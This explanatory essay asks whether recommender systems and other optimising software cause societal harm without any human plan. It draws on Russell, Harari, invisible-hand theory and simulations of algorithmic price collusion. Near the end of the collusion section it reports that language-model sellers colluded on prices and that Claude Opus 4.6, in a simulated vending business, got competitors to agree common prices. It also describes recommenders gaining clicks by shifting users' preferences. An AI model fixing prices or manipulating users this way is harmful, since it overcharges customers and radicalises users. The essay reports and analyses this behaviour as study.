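# Whether an Optimising System Can Cause Societal Harm as an Agent Without a Human Plan

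## The claim and the premises it rests on

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a website or app sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or the films on a Netflix home page. Some writers argue that these systems have damaged whole societies by spreading hatred or pushing people towards political extremes, and that nobody at the companies meant this to happen. In the boldest version, the software itself was the agent of the damage. Two especially well-known statements of that claim come from a computer scientist and a historian.

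In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) considers algorithms that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the software presents. He argues that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to present things the user already likes. If the software can predict a user's clicks well, it can show items that the user will click, which raises revenue. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making people more extreme. He lists among the consequences the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract beneath the world's democracies and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO, and describes the human contribution only as "a helping hand".

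That causal chain is long, and the passage supports few of its links. Russell supports the predictability of extremists with a parenthetical remark that there may be articles die-hard centrists reliably click on, but it is hard to imagine what they would be. He is more cautious in his one endnote than in the text. There he writes that simple supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples to predict a response, may not have the effect unless a company wraps it in A/B testing (explained below). Bandit algorithms and reinforcement learners, which learn from the results of their own choices, will have it if they keep some representation of the user's state or history. He cites no measurement of anybody's preferences in the note, and it is an open question whether the mechanism operates on real platforms.

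The historian Yuval Noah Harari devotes a chapter of *Nexus* (2024) to how computers differ from printing presses. He applies the same contrast to Myanmar in a passage reproduced in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*. He writes that in 2016–17 Facebook's algorithms were "making active and fateful decisions by themselves", more like newspaper editors than like presses. He contrasts the Buddhist cleric Wirathu, whose hate-filled posts the algorithms recommended to hundreds of thousands of people, with Vithuddha, an abbot who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims from rioters. Harari argues that the algorithms could have promoted sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

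The two claims rest on different premises. Russell's requires that the software alter what people want. Harari's doesn't, since it is enough that the ranking showed Wirathu's posts to people who would otherwise not have seen them, but it depends much more on the word "decided". Knowing what the software does helps in judging how well that word fits.

### How a recommender works

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, argues that the process follows a simple logic that is much the same on every large platform.

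When a user opens the app, the system may have to choose from billions of posts in a fraction of a second. So it first makes a quick, rough pass, called candidate generation, that cuts the pool to a few hundred items. Facebook's pool has mostly consisted of posts from friends and from pages the user follows, while YouTube's can include any video.

A slower model then predicts, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like, comment on or reshare it, or the number of minutes they will spend viewing it. It bases this on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity comes mainly from behaviour, so two people are similar if they have engaged with many of the same things. By the essay's arithmetic, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions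 for any single person are poor. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are accurate in the aggregate, when the system finds a post that will do well with a large crowd or matches an obscure one to the few people who want it.

Next the system turns the predictions into a single score. Facebook's formula of 2018, under the name "meaningful social interactions", had roughly this form, which the essay pieces together from the company's own descriptions and from documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked:

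score = affinity × (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + w₃ × p₃ + …)

Each p is the probability, predicted by machine learning, of one kind of response, such as a like or a comment. Each w is the weight of that response, which people at the company set by hand. Affinity measures how close the user is to whoever posted the item.

The weights given to likes and comments can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, two posts have equal affinity. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If a like and a comment both count 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment counts 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34. B ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than three likes. Only the weight has changed, and nobody has looked at what either post says. If people mostly comment in order to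 argue, the higher weight on comments has moved a post that provokes arguments up the feed.

The system then sorts the candidates by score and adjusts the list. It spreads out posts from the same person or on the same topic, so that one prolific friend does not fill the screen. It may lower a post that another model rates as likely hate speech, and it mixes in some unfamiliar material to find out whether the user wants it. A post's position matters a great deal even when the software removes nothing. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

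The system records what the user does next, and engineers retrain the model on these records. The new data are therefore reactions to what the previous version showed people. If the system never showed a topic, there are no clicks from which a later version could learn how appealing it is.

A second loop, the A/B test, runs around all this. Engineers give a changed version of the recommender to a random group of users, leave a comparable group on the old one, and keep whichever version does better on the figure the company cares about. Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, told Computing, in *Social media*, that a platform can "A/B test its way to increasing engagement". This outer loop is the reason for the exception in Russell's endnote. A ranking model may optimise only for the next click, but a company that tests versions for weeks and keeps the winner can end up with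 one that wins because of its effect on people over those weeks, and the staff who approve it may have seen only the figure.

Ranking systems used to depend on human judgement at more points. In 2010 Facebook used a formula called EdgeRank, and engineers set by hand how much a photo counted relative to a text post and how to calculate closeness between users. A model now learns these things separately for each user. People still choose which responses to predict, how much weight each carries, and what counts as winning a test. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that engineers have very little control over the *effects* of their systems, though it concedes this is debatable. Engineers can lack that control even when they have complete control over the settings.

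### Objectives, harms and plans

An optimising system is one that selects its outputs to raise a measured quantity, or that its makers select because it raises that quantity. A recommender under A/B testing fits both descriptions. The claim centres on the system's objective, which is the quantity its makers build or train it to raise. YouTube ranked videos by click-through until 2012 and has since ranked them by expected watch time. Netflix originally tried to suggest films that the user would rate highly out of five.

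Most social media objectives are some form of engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. A company may care more about advertising revenue, or about users who are glad they came, but it has no good way to tell how showing one person one post at one moment serves those goals. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post, so it is used as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The gap between the two can be wide. While YouTube ranked by clicks, sexualised thumbnails spread across the site because a thumbnail can attract clicks however bad the video is. Russell doubts that writing better objectives could close such gaps. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his argument that nobody can list every goal and exception in a reward function and weight each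 correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

Societal harm means damage to many people or to shared institutions, rather than a loss to one user. Ethnic violence and the collapse of trust in elections are clear cases. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since clickbait is an annoyance to each user, but a hundred million wasted evenings might add up to societal harm.

A human plan is a person's or group's aim to bring about the harm, either as an end or as a means to something else. People easily see plans where there are none, as an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay shows. Web advertisements often feature revolting images, such as earwax and toenail fungus. These images spread without anyone wanting to disgust the public, though a reader may well suspect malice. So few people click on any advertisement that the system records a success if one person in a thousand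 clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, and it records nothing about the people who left the page in disgust. An advertiser who has noticed this pattern and picks a revolting picture for its clicks does have a plan, because disgust is then a means to get clicks.

A person can be at fault for harm they did not plan. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish several grades of fault. If a man burns leaves in his garden and the smoke ruins his neighbour's washing, for example, his grade of fault depends on what he had in mind.

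| Grade of fault | What he had in mind |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | He lights the fire in order to ruin the washing. |
| Knowledge | He only wants to be rid of the leaves, but he sees the washing, feels the wind and knows the smoke will reach it. |
| Recklessness | The wind keeps shifting. He realises that the smoke may reach the washing and takes the chance. |
| Negligence | He never looks over the fence, though any careful person would have. |
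| Blameless ignorance | He looks, sees an empty line and still air, and lights the fire. The neighbour then hangs out the washing and a wind gets up. |

Only the man in the top row has a plan, so the statement that nobody planned a harm rules out very little. People may still have known exactly what would happen and gone ahead for the sake of something else. Computing shows how the grades can get mixed up. Its article describes extremist rabbit holes as a side effect of maximising attention, which the companies did not set out to produce, and then adds that the companies have resisted change despite clear evidence of harm. If both statements are right, the companies still had no plan to cause harm, but they moved up from the bottom row when they learned what their product was doing and left it running unchanged.

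### What "the algorithm did it" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and a good deal of the dispute comes from people sliding between them.

Saying that an algorithm caused harm can mean that without it the harm would not have happened, or would have been smaller. An icy road causes a crash in this sense, though nobody blames the road. Harm usually has more than one cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects to the choice between "YouTube's algorithm pushes users into rabbit holes" and "it's users' natural behavior", because such effects emerge from the two together, just as adding a road to a network can slow the traffic on all of it. The essay also says that researchers are not close to observing these feedback loops between users and the algorithm in full.

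The algorithm may instead have been an *instrument*, which people used to do harm as a propagandist uses a printing press. Facebook took this view in its public statement about Myanmar, when it admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". In the passage that The Monday Morning Memo reproduces, Harari objects that this shifts most of the responsibility onto the users and makes the company guilty, at most, of failing to act.

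Harari wants to say that the algorithm was an *agent*, the author of the choice. *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with him, carries the summary that AI is "not a tool, but an alien agent". His claim depends heavily on his remark that the algorithms "could have" recommended something else. In one sense they clearly could have, since a different post would have ranked first if its predicted score had been higher. No printing press responds to results in this way, and some philosophers would accept that responsiveness as a thin kind of agency. But with the predictions and weights as they were, the cooking class would not have ranked first, and the people who could change the weights worked at Facebook. An editor can reject a story because it might get someone killed, even if it would increase circulation, but a ranking formula doesn't take that risk into account unless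 somebody adds it.

The strongest claim is that the algorithm deserves blame. Blame ordinarily requires some understanding of what one is doing and to whom. Most people would call a dog that bites a postman an agent, but the postman's legal claim is against the owner. Russell compares the click-maximiser to "any rational entity", which suggests agency. But in his BBC Reith Lectures, as Computing reports, he said that these algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds", which is hard to reconcile with blaming them. Harari's wording, that Facebook's algorithms "committed" problematic acts, is closer to an accusation.

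These claims also need different kinds of support, because a well-run experiment can show that a ranking rule caused something, but no experiment can show that the rule is to blame.

### The five premises

With the senses apart, the full claim comes out as an argument with five premises:

1. Serious social harm can arise without anyone's planning it.
2. Optimising a narrow objective can produce such harm.
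3. Recommender systems that companies have deployed have in fact produced it.
4. The system is an agent of the harm, and not merely a cause or an instrument.
5. No human planned it.

The first premise does not depend on computers. Harari says in the prologue to *Nexus* that the tendency to create powerful things with unintended consequences started with the invention of religion, long before steam engines or AI. The second premise is about what is possible, so a mathematical model or a simulation could support it without showing what happened on Facebook. The third is about what did happen there, and testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened if the posts had been ordered differently. The fourth is largely a question of what counts as an agent. The fifth is about people inside and outside the company, and the evidence for it is in memos, testimony and decisions.

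The premises can fail separately because they rest on different grounds. A reader might accept the second premise but not the third, granting that a click-maximiser could radicalise people but doubting that any has done so on a large scale, perhaps because those who watch extreme videos went looking for them. Another might think the harm is real but the talk of agency is confused, and put recommenders in the same class as a badly designed road junction. If the third and fifth premises are both true, the first two follow, because anything that has happened can happen. But showing that unplanned harm is possible, and that optimisation can cause it, does not show that it has occurred.

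The fourth and fifth premises are the two that people most often treat as one. A harm can be unintended without any agent having caused it, as when someone slips on an icy road. A human plan would not rule out agency in the system either. If a government tuned a recommender to stir up hatred of a minority, the recommender might still count as an agent, for the same reasons that would make it one without a government involved.

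## Social harms that nobody planned

Long before computers, philosophers noticed that societies can develop in ways nobody intended. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design", a phrase later writers borrowed. In his examples, the man who first claimed a field and promised it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, and the man who first lined up behind a leader did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy men would later use as a pretext to seize his possessions. The second example is a harm, although Ferguson's admirers mostly quote him to praise markets and customs.

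Ferguson also doubted historians' claims that Romulus designed Rome and Lycurgus designed Sparta. He thought it more likely that each man took a leading part among people who already wanted the same institutions. He attributed this mistake to a habit of mind: "An author and a work, like cause and effect, are perpetually coupled together."

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton listed five reasons why actions have results that people didn't intend. People may be ignorant of relevant facts. They may make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore later effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require an act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour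 it describes and so turn out to be false. Only the first two are simply failures of knowledge. Someone focused on an immediate interest could often have found out what would happen, so "unanticipated" consequences can involve several of the grades of fault.

### A bank run

Merton later used a bank run to illustrate a prediction that makes itself true. In an invented example, a hundred people have each deposited £1,000 in a bank. The bank holds £20,000 in cash and has lent out the other £80,000. If it had to sell those loans in a hurry, it would get half their value. Everyone's money is safe as long as most people leave theirs in the bank.

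Then a false rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. If all the depositors turn up on the same day, the bank can raise only £60,000, so the first sixty in the queue get all their money and the last forty get nothing. A depositor who thinks the rumour is nonsense, but expects the neighbours to believe it, still has good reason to get to the bank early, and the queue that forms causes the bank to fail.

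Bank runs cause serious harm. Thousands of American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, many of them after runs, and people who had taken no part in a run lost their savings and their jobs. None of the depositors in the example wanted the bank to fail or gained from its failure, though many of them could see it coming.

### Explanations without a designer

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick named accounts of this kind "invisible-hand explanations", after Adam Smith's phrase about markets. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) restates the idea: a pattern that looks as if only conscious design could have produced it turns out to come from people who had no such pattern in mind. Nozick described two mechanisms. In an equilibrium process, each person adjusts to local conditions and thereby changes the conditions for the people nearby. A filter removes everything that does not fit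 a pattern. Recommender systems plausibly involve both, since people who make videos adjust to what gets views, and A/B testing filters versions of the software. The term does not imply approval, and Nozick says that some patterns of this kind are undesirable.

It is easy to make up such stories and hard to tell which of them are real explanations. In 1978 the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit tried to set out the conditions a real explanation must meet. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) reports her account and tightens it. The explanation has to start from a stage at which the pattern does not yet exist, give people ordinary beliefs and aims that do not include a picture of the final result, and show how each stage leads to the next. Ullmann-Margalit asked that the story sound like the normal course of events. Curren objects that this is a poor test, and that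 the explanation should instead state the principles that carry people from one situation to the next, such as that they do what they believe will best get them what they want.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation meets the stricter standard. Seventy households, thirty-five black and thirty-five white, live along a line in random order. Each household wants only that its own colour not be in the minority among its own house and the four on either side. A dissatisfied household moves to the nearest place that satisfies it. After two rounds of moves, every household is satisfied and they live in six segregated clusters.

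Given its rules, Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are *enough* to produce segregation, but it doesn't explain how Chicago became segregated. American cities had racially restrictive covenants and a federal mortgage insurer that avoided black neighbourhoods, both entirely deliberate. To show that mild preferences caused segregation in a particular city, a historian needs evidence about that city. The doctoral thesis *Invisible-hand Explanations* (2011) records two standing complaints about such explanations: that they don't convincingly show the outcomes were unintended, and that they assume away rulers, agreements and moral concerns.

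Curren adds that explaining how a pattern began does not necessarily explain why it persists. Ullmann-Margalit answered with a second type of explanation, in which something like natural selection preserves the institutions that serve a society well. For example, a Hopi rain ceremony might last because it brings a scattered people together. Curren finds this type of explanation highly problematic. The usual difficulty with such explanations is that nobody can identify what does the selecting. At a company that runs A/B tests, people can identify it, because a team keeps the winning version and there is a record of the metric it won on.

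The bank run doesn't fit one of these conditions. Ullmann-Margalit required that people neither intend nor foresee the outcome, but many depositors foresee the run. Curren thinks this condition is too strict. A farmer may predict the price of beets, and even try to push it there, without having any effect on it. He suggests requiring only that no person or group combines the foresight, effort and power to bring the result about.

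Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, relaxes the condition further, using an example from John Millar, an eighteenth-century pupil of Smith. Millar argued that slavery ended because conquest brought in more slaves than masters could watch. Unwatched slaves worked less and cost more to coerce, so owners found it cheaper to pay them. Tieffenbach argues that this explanation would still hold if the owners had known that paying their slaves would end slavery, just as a doctor may know that a treatment will lead to a patient's death without intending to kill. An outcome can therefore be foreseen but unplanned, which makes the first premise easier to defend but weaker as an excuse, as with the man who knew where his smoke would go. Tieffenbach also argues that the explanation would hold even if each owner had paid his slaves in order to help end slavery, as long as the owners saw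 the result as the sum of their separate actions and not as something they were doing together. Such cases don't support the first premise, because each owner would have had a plan of his own.

### Hidden hands and conspiracies

Nozick also named the opposite case, the hidden-hand explanation, in which events that look accidental or unconnected turn out to come from a design. Suppose the rumour about the bank came from a speculator who had bet on its shares falling. The depositors would behave exactly as they did before, so discovering the difference would require finding the speculator rather than studying the depositors.

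A process that looks spontaneous from the inside can also be designed. Nozick considers institutions whose founders arrange the incentives so that people following their own interests will produce a chosen pattern, which is "invisible to those within the institution but not to its designers". He leaves open whether this counts as an invisible hand. An unplanned process can also become deliberate. In his sketch of how a ruling class might arise, rich parents at first merely want their children to go to good schools and marry well, and the resulting class begins to maintain itself on purpose only later.

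The philosopher Karl Popper is the usual authority for doubting that social events are secretly planned. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted it and conspired to bring it about. He granted that conspiracies happen, but argued that conspirators seldom get what they planned, so most social phenomena are not what anyone designed.

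Charles Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replied that Popper had refuted a view no sane person holds, that *every* social event is the work of successful plotters. Denying that view leaves room for many successful plots. Pigden's best case is the English revolution of 1688, in which noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, William raised an army without revealing its purpose, James II's leading officers deserted him by prior arrangement, and the plot succeeded. Blunder cannot simply replace conspiracy as an explanation, because a blunder is usually a plan gone wrong. The plotters who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 helped to bring about the collapse of the Soviet state, which they had wanted to prevent, but a proper explanation of that collapse has to include their plot.

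Pigden also works through a case in which the evidence is evenly balanced. When George II came to the throne, he delayed announcing who would be his chief minister, and the rival factions in Parliament bid for his favour by voting him an exceptionally large income. The Queen may have seen the advantage and arranged the delay, someone may have persuaded an undecided King to keep quiet about his indecision, or he may have dithered and benefited by luck. Pigden finds nothing in Popper that favours any of these explanations over the others. A memorandum, or testimony from a courtier who overheard something, would help to decide between them.

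Galbraith (2022) argues in *Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique of the Conspiracy Theory* that Pigden misread Popper. On his reading, Popper was criticising a kind of social science that stops once it has found somebody's intentions, and would probably have agreed that particular conspiracy theories deserve consideration. If so, Popper and Pigden disagree about less than it seems. Neither gives grounds to *presume* that a harm was unplanned. The claim that Facebook's managers did not want violence in Myanmar is about particular people, and it needs the same sort of evidence as the claim about the Queen.

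### Prices that no one agreed on

Records from real institutions are incomplete, and the people involved have reasons to lie. Economists who study pricing software can avoid both problems by programming every seller themselves, so they know each seller's exact objective and whether the sellers can communicate.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (*American Economic Review*, 2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues had two pricing programs compete as simulated sellers of similar products over a very long series of rounds. In each round, both programs simultaneously chose one of fifteen prices, customers bought more from the cheaper seller, and each seller received its profit. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them how demand worked or given them any instructions about the rival.

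Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and a price. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. An entry is an estimate, Q, of how much profit will follow, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program revises the entry it has just used:

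new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate. The discount factor δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, sets how much future profit counts. At first the program picks many prices at random. In later rounds it experiments less and charges the price with the highest Q more often.

In the main version each item cost 1 to make. Two sellers who each set the best price for a single round, given what the other charges, would settle at about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 each per round. If they acted as one monopolist they would charge about 1.92 and earn about 0.34 each. The economists measured where the programs ended up between these points:

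profit gain = (profit earned − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means a perfect cartel. The programs averaged a gain of about 85% in the main version, or a profit of roughly 0.32 each per round. When the economists varied the learning settings, the average gain was mostly between 70% and 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and to 56% with four.

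High prices alone might mean only that the programs had learned badly. To check, the economists waited until the strategies had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price in the next round. Both prices stayed low for a while, then climbed back to their earlier levels over several rounds. The price war usually cost the first seller more than it had gained from the cut. Much the same threat holds human cartels together. When the economists made the programs ignore future profits, which made punishment pointless, or removed their memory of past prices, which made it impossible, profits fell much closer to the competitive level.

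Critics have questioned how far these results apply outside simulations. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that such slow learning makes the method a poor guide to real markets. A company could train its software in simulation first, but it would then have to simulate its rivals too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices fall close to the competitive level if a program also updates its estimates for the prices it did not charge, by working out what they would have earned. So an engineer who never considers collusion can still raise or lower what customers pay by choosing a learning rule.

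Later work found that algorithms can reach the same profits in more than one way. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced sellers with simulated traders that learn by reinforcement in a financial market. In some conditions the traders punished one another for trading too aggressively, much as Calvano's sellers did. In noisier markets they made high profits because, after some unlucky losses, they had all given up on aggressive trading and never tried it again. The economists call this artificial stupidity. The two behaviours are hard to tell apart from profits alone.

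The objection about speed does not apply to language models, because they have already learned something about business in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's, with plain instructions to seek long-run profit and no mention of collusion. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the prices, and the models' notes to themselves mentioned the risk of starting a price war.

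Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that sellers run by language models colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more readily than others. Andon Labs (2026), which tests AI models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors, proposed common prices and got them to agree. The company had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, but had not suggested fixing prices.

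Some evidence also comes from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The study infers adoption from sudden changes in how a station sets its prices, so it is weaker evidence about the mechanism than a simulation, but much better evidence that customers paid more.

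### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies and "concerted practices", a looser category that still requires some knowing cooperation. Under either law, a company may watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. Two petrol stations facing each other generally break no law if both keep their prices high because each expects the other to match any cut.

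Drawing the line there is practical because a court can order people not to make agreements, but it can hardly order a shopkeeper to ignore a competitor's prices. As long as the sellers were human, keeping prices high together also usually took communication, which left evidence.

When people agree to fix prices and then use software to do it, the harm is easy to trace to a human plan. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015 to fixing prices with other sellers. They had written code to carry out their agreement. Calvano's sellers harm customers in much the same way without any agreement. Each company could truthfully say that it had bought a program to maximise profit and had never spoken to its competitor.

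*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), by the economist Joseph Harrington, proposes that regulators examine the pricing program itself. They could feed it invented market data, see whether it punishes a rival's price cuts, and prohibit programs that do. This would be easier than proving what two managers had in mind, but a ban would need care because companies also match each other's price cuts in ordinary competition. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers *common* pricing algorithms, which two or more companies use and which draw on competitors' data. It does not clearly cover two companies whose separate programs have each learned to keep prices high. In the vending-machine case, the emails contain an explicit agreement, and a court would have to decide whether an agreement made by a company's software counts as the company's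 own.

### Where the agents are

Bank runs are enough to establish the first premise, that serious harm can arise without anyone planning it. The pricing experiments show that software can take the place of people in causing unplanned harm, and that the harm can include something as organised as a system of punishment. They are weaker evidence that such harm can be serious, because overcharging does far less damage than ethnic violence.

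These cases don't support the claim that an algorithm was the agent. A bank run involves a hundred agents, each trying to save £1,000, and no further agent carries out the run as a whole. Likewise, no agent in Schelling's model carries out the segregation. Calvano's two programs are harder to classify, because each responds to the other in a way that protects its own profits, which may be enough for the thin kind of agency. Even then, there would be two agents, each setting one price, and the cartel would be a pattern in their interaction. Insisting that such a pattern must have an author repeats the mistake that Ferguson found in the histories of Rome and Sparta.

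A recommender, unlike a bank run, is a single system that might be called an agent. One company trains it towards one objective, and it selects what each user sees.

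## How optimising a narrow objective can cause harm

The second premise, that optimising a narrow objective can cause serious social harm, is easier to test if we separate three mechanisms that writers on recommender systems tend to conflate. Neglect occurs when the objective leaves out a harm. Feedback occurs when a system's outputs change the data that engineers use to train the next version. An incentive to shift preferences exists when a system scores higher by changing what users want. Russell's claim requires this incentive, but neglect is enough to support Harari's.

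### Costs that the objective leaves out

A factory that pays nothing for polluting a river will pollute it whenever that is cheaper than the alternative, even if its owner does not want to harm it. A formula that ranks posts only by clicks can cause harm in the same way. In a hypothetical example, two posts about a local dispute each reach 50 million people. An accurate report gets clicks from 4% of them. A false rumour gets clicks from 5%, and it also leads one person in 100,000 to threaten a neighbour. The formula ranks the rumour higher because it gets 500,000 more clicks. The rumour also leads to 500 threats, but these do not affect its score.

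Vendrov and Nixon argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that companies use thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of the world's computing power to optimise metrics that are weakly correlated with what users care about. More powerful optimisation can do more harm by neglecting what a metric leaves out. A system that picks the most clickable of ten posts will probably pick a harmless one, because all ten are likely to be harmless, but a system that picks from a billion is much more likely to find the rare post that gets clicks by frightening people.

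Maximising clicks causes harm only if harmful content attracts clicks. If hateful posts put people off, a click-maximiser would bury them without anyone telling it to. The damage done by an objective that ignores harm therefore depends on what people click on, which can't be worked out by thinking about algorithms. Vendrov and Nixon listed political radicalisation and harm to relationships among the side effects of recommenders, but in 2021 they added a note accepting that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative".

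### Data that the system has shaped

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated recommendation systems that are retrained on behaviour their own recommendations have influenced. They found that this retraining made users behave more alike without making them any better off.

A system that chooses videos by past clicks can collect misleading data about what a person likes. Suppose a woman likes cooking videos and football videos equally, and clicks on half of whatever the system shows her. The system happens to start with cooking, she clicks, and from then on it shows her the topic with more recorded clicks. After a hundred videos, the record contains about fifty clicks on cooking and none on football. The next version of the model, trained on this record, will treat her as someone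 who only likes cooking. Her tastes haven't changed, and narrowing what she saw produced no extra clicks, because she would have clicked on football videos just as often.

Feedback can also change who uses the service. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The remaining audience may be easier to predict, so the recommender appears to have improved. Individual users can change too, and the paper cites research in which seeing a fake news story made people more inclined to think it accurate. Krueger and colleagues call all such effects "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning that an algorithm changes the distribution of its own future inputs.

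Krauth argues in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, that feedback makes it difficult to reason about cause and effect in these systems, and that direct experiments are often infeasible. Feedback also amplifies whatever came first, whether that is sport or extremist politics, so it doesn't explain on its own why a whole population would move towards extremes.

### An incentive to change the user

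Russell's mechanism would provide that explanation. Suppose a system recommends one item to a user in each of two rounds. The user initially clicks on a moderate item with probability 0.5 and on an extreme item with probability 0.4. Seeing an extreme item, whether or not they click on it, raises their probability of clicking on later extreme items to 0.8. Their probability of clicking on moderate items stays at 0.5.

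| Round 1 | Round 2 | Expected clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Moderate | Extreme | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Extreme | Moderate | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Extreme | Extreme | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A myopic system is trained to increase only the immediate response to each output. In the first round, a moderate item has 0.5 expected clicks and an extreme item has 0.4, so the system shows the moderate one. This does not change the user, so it shows another moderate item in the second round, for a total of 1.0 expected clicks. A system that plans over both rounds shows extreme items and gets 1.2 expected clicks, with 0.1 fewer in the first round and 0.3 more in the second.

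If the system plans further ahead, a smaller change in the user is enough. Suppose an extreme item raised the later probability only to 0.55. Moderate items would score higher over two rounds, 1.0 to 0.95, but extreme items would score higher over four, 2.05 to 2.0, and their lead would grow with every further round.

A myopic system can end up showing the user much the same feed as the planner by accident. If one of the unfamiliar items it mixes in is extreme, the user's probability of clicking extreme items jumps to 0.8, and the system will show extreme items from then on because they now get the most immediate clicks. Unlike the planner, which chose the first extreme item because of its effect on the user, the myopic system would have tried that item regardless of the effect.

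A/B tests can also select a model that behaves like the planner but doesn't plan ahead. Suppose a company has two myopic models. Model A estimates click probabilities correctly. Model B learned from unrepresentative data and overestimates the click probability of the first extreme item as 0.55, so it shows that item. The engineers test each model on 100,000 users and count the clicks over both rounds. Model A gets about 100,000 clicks and model B gets about 120,000, so the engineers keep B. B gets more clicks because showing the extreme item changes the users, who then click more in the second round. If the engineers had counted only the first round, A would have won by 50,000 clicks to 40,000.

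### Whether selection can undo myopia

Krueger and colleagues tested this possibility on real learning algorithms in very simple environments. They call an incentive *present* when some behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* when the learner would not learn to act on it however long it trained. Engineers may rely on incentives staying hidden without realising it. For example, a news recommender could raise its score by driving away unpredictable readers, but a myopic one, which optimises only its immediate score, would not learn to do this.

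The outer loop used population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the settings. A/B testing is similar in that both methods keep whatever scored well, regardless of why.

One of the tests is a game that a learner plays against its own past self. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point to the current round but takes one point off the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round counts in training and the learner should defect.

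Standard learners almost always defected without the outer loop, but adding it to a large population often led them to cooperate, even though the rewards stayed the same. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made cooperation more likely.

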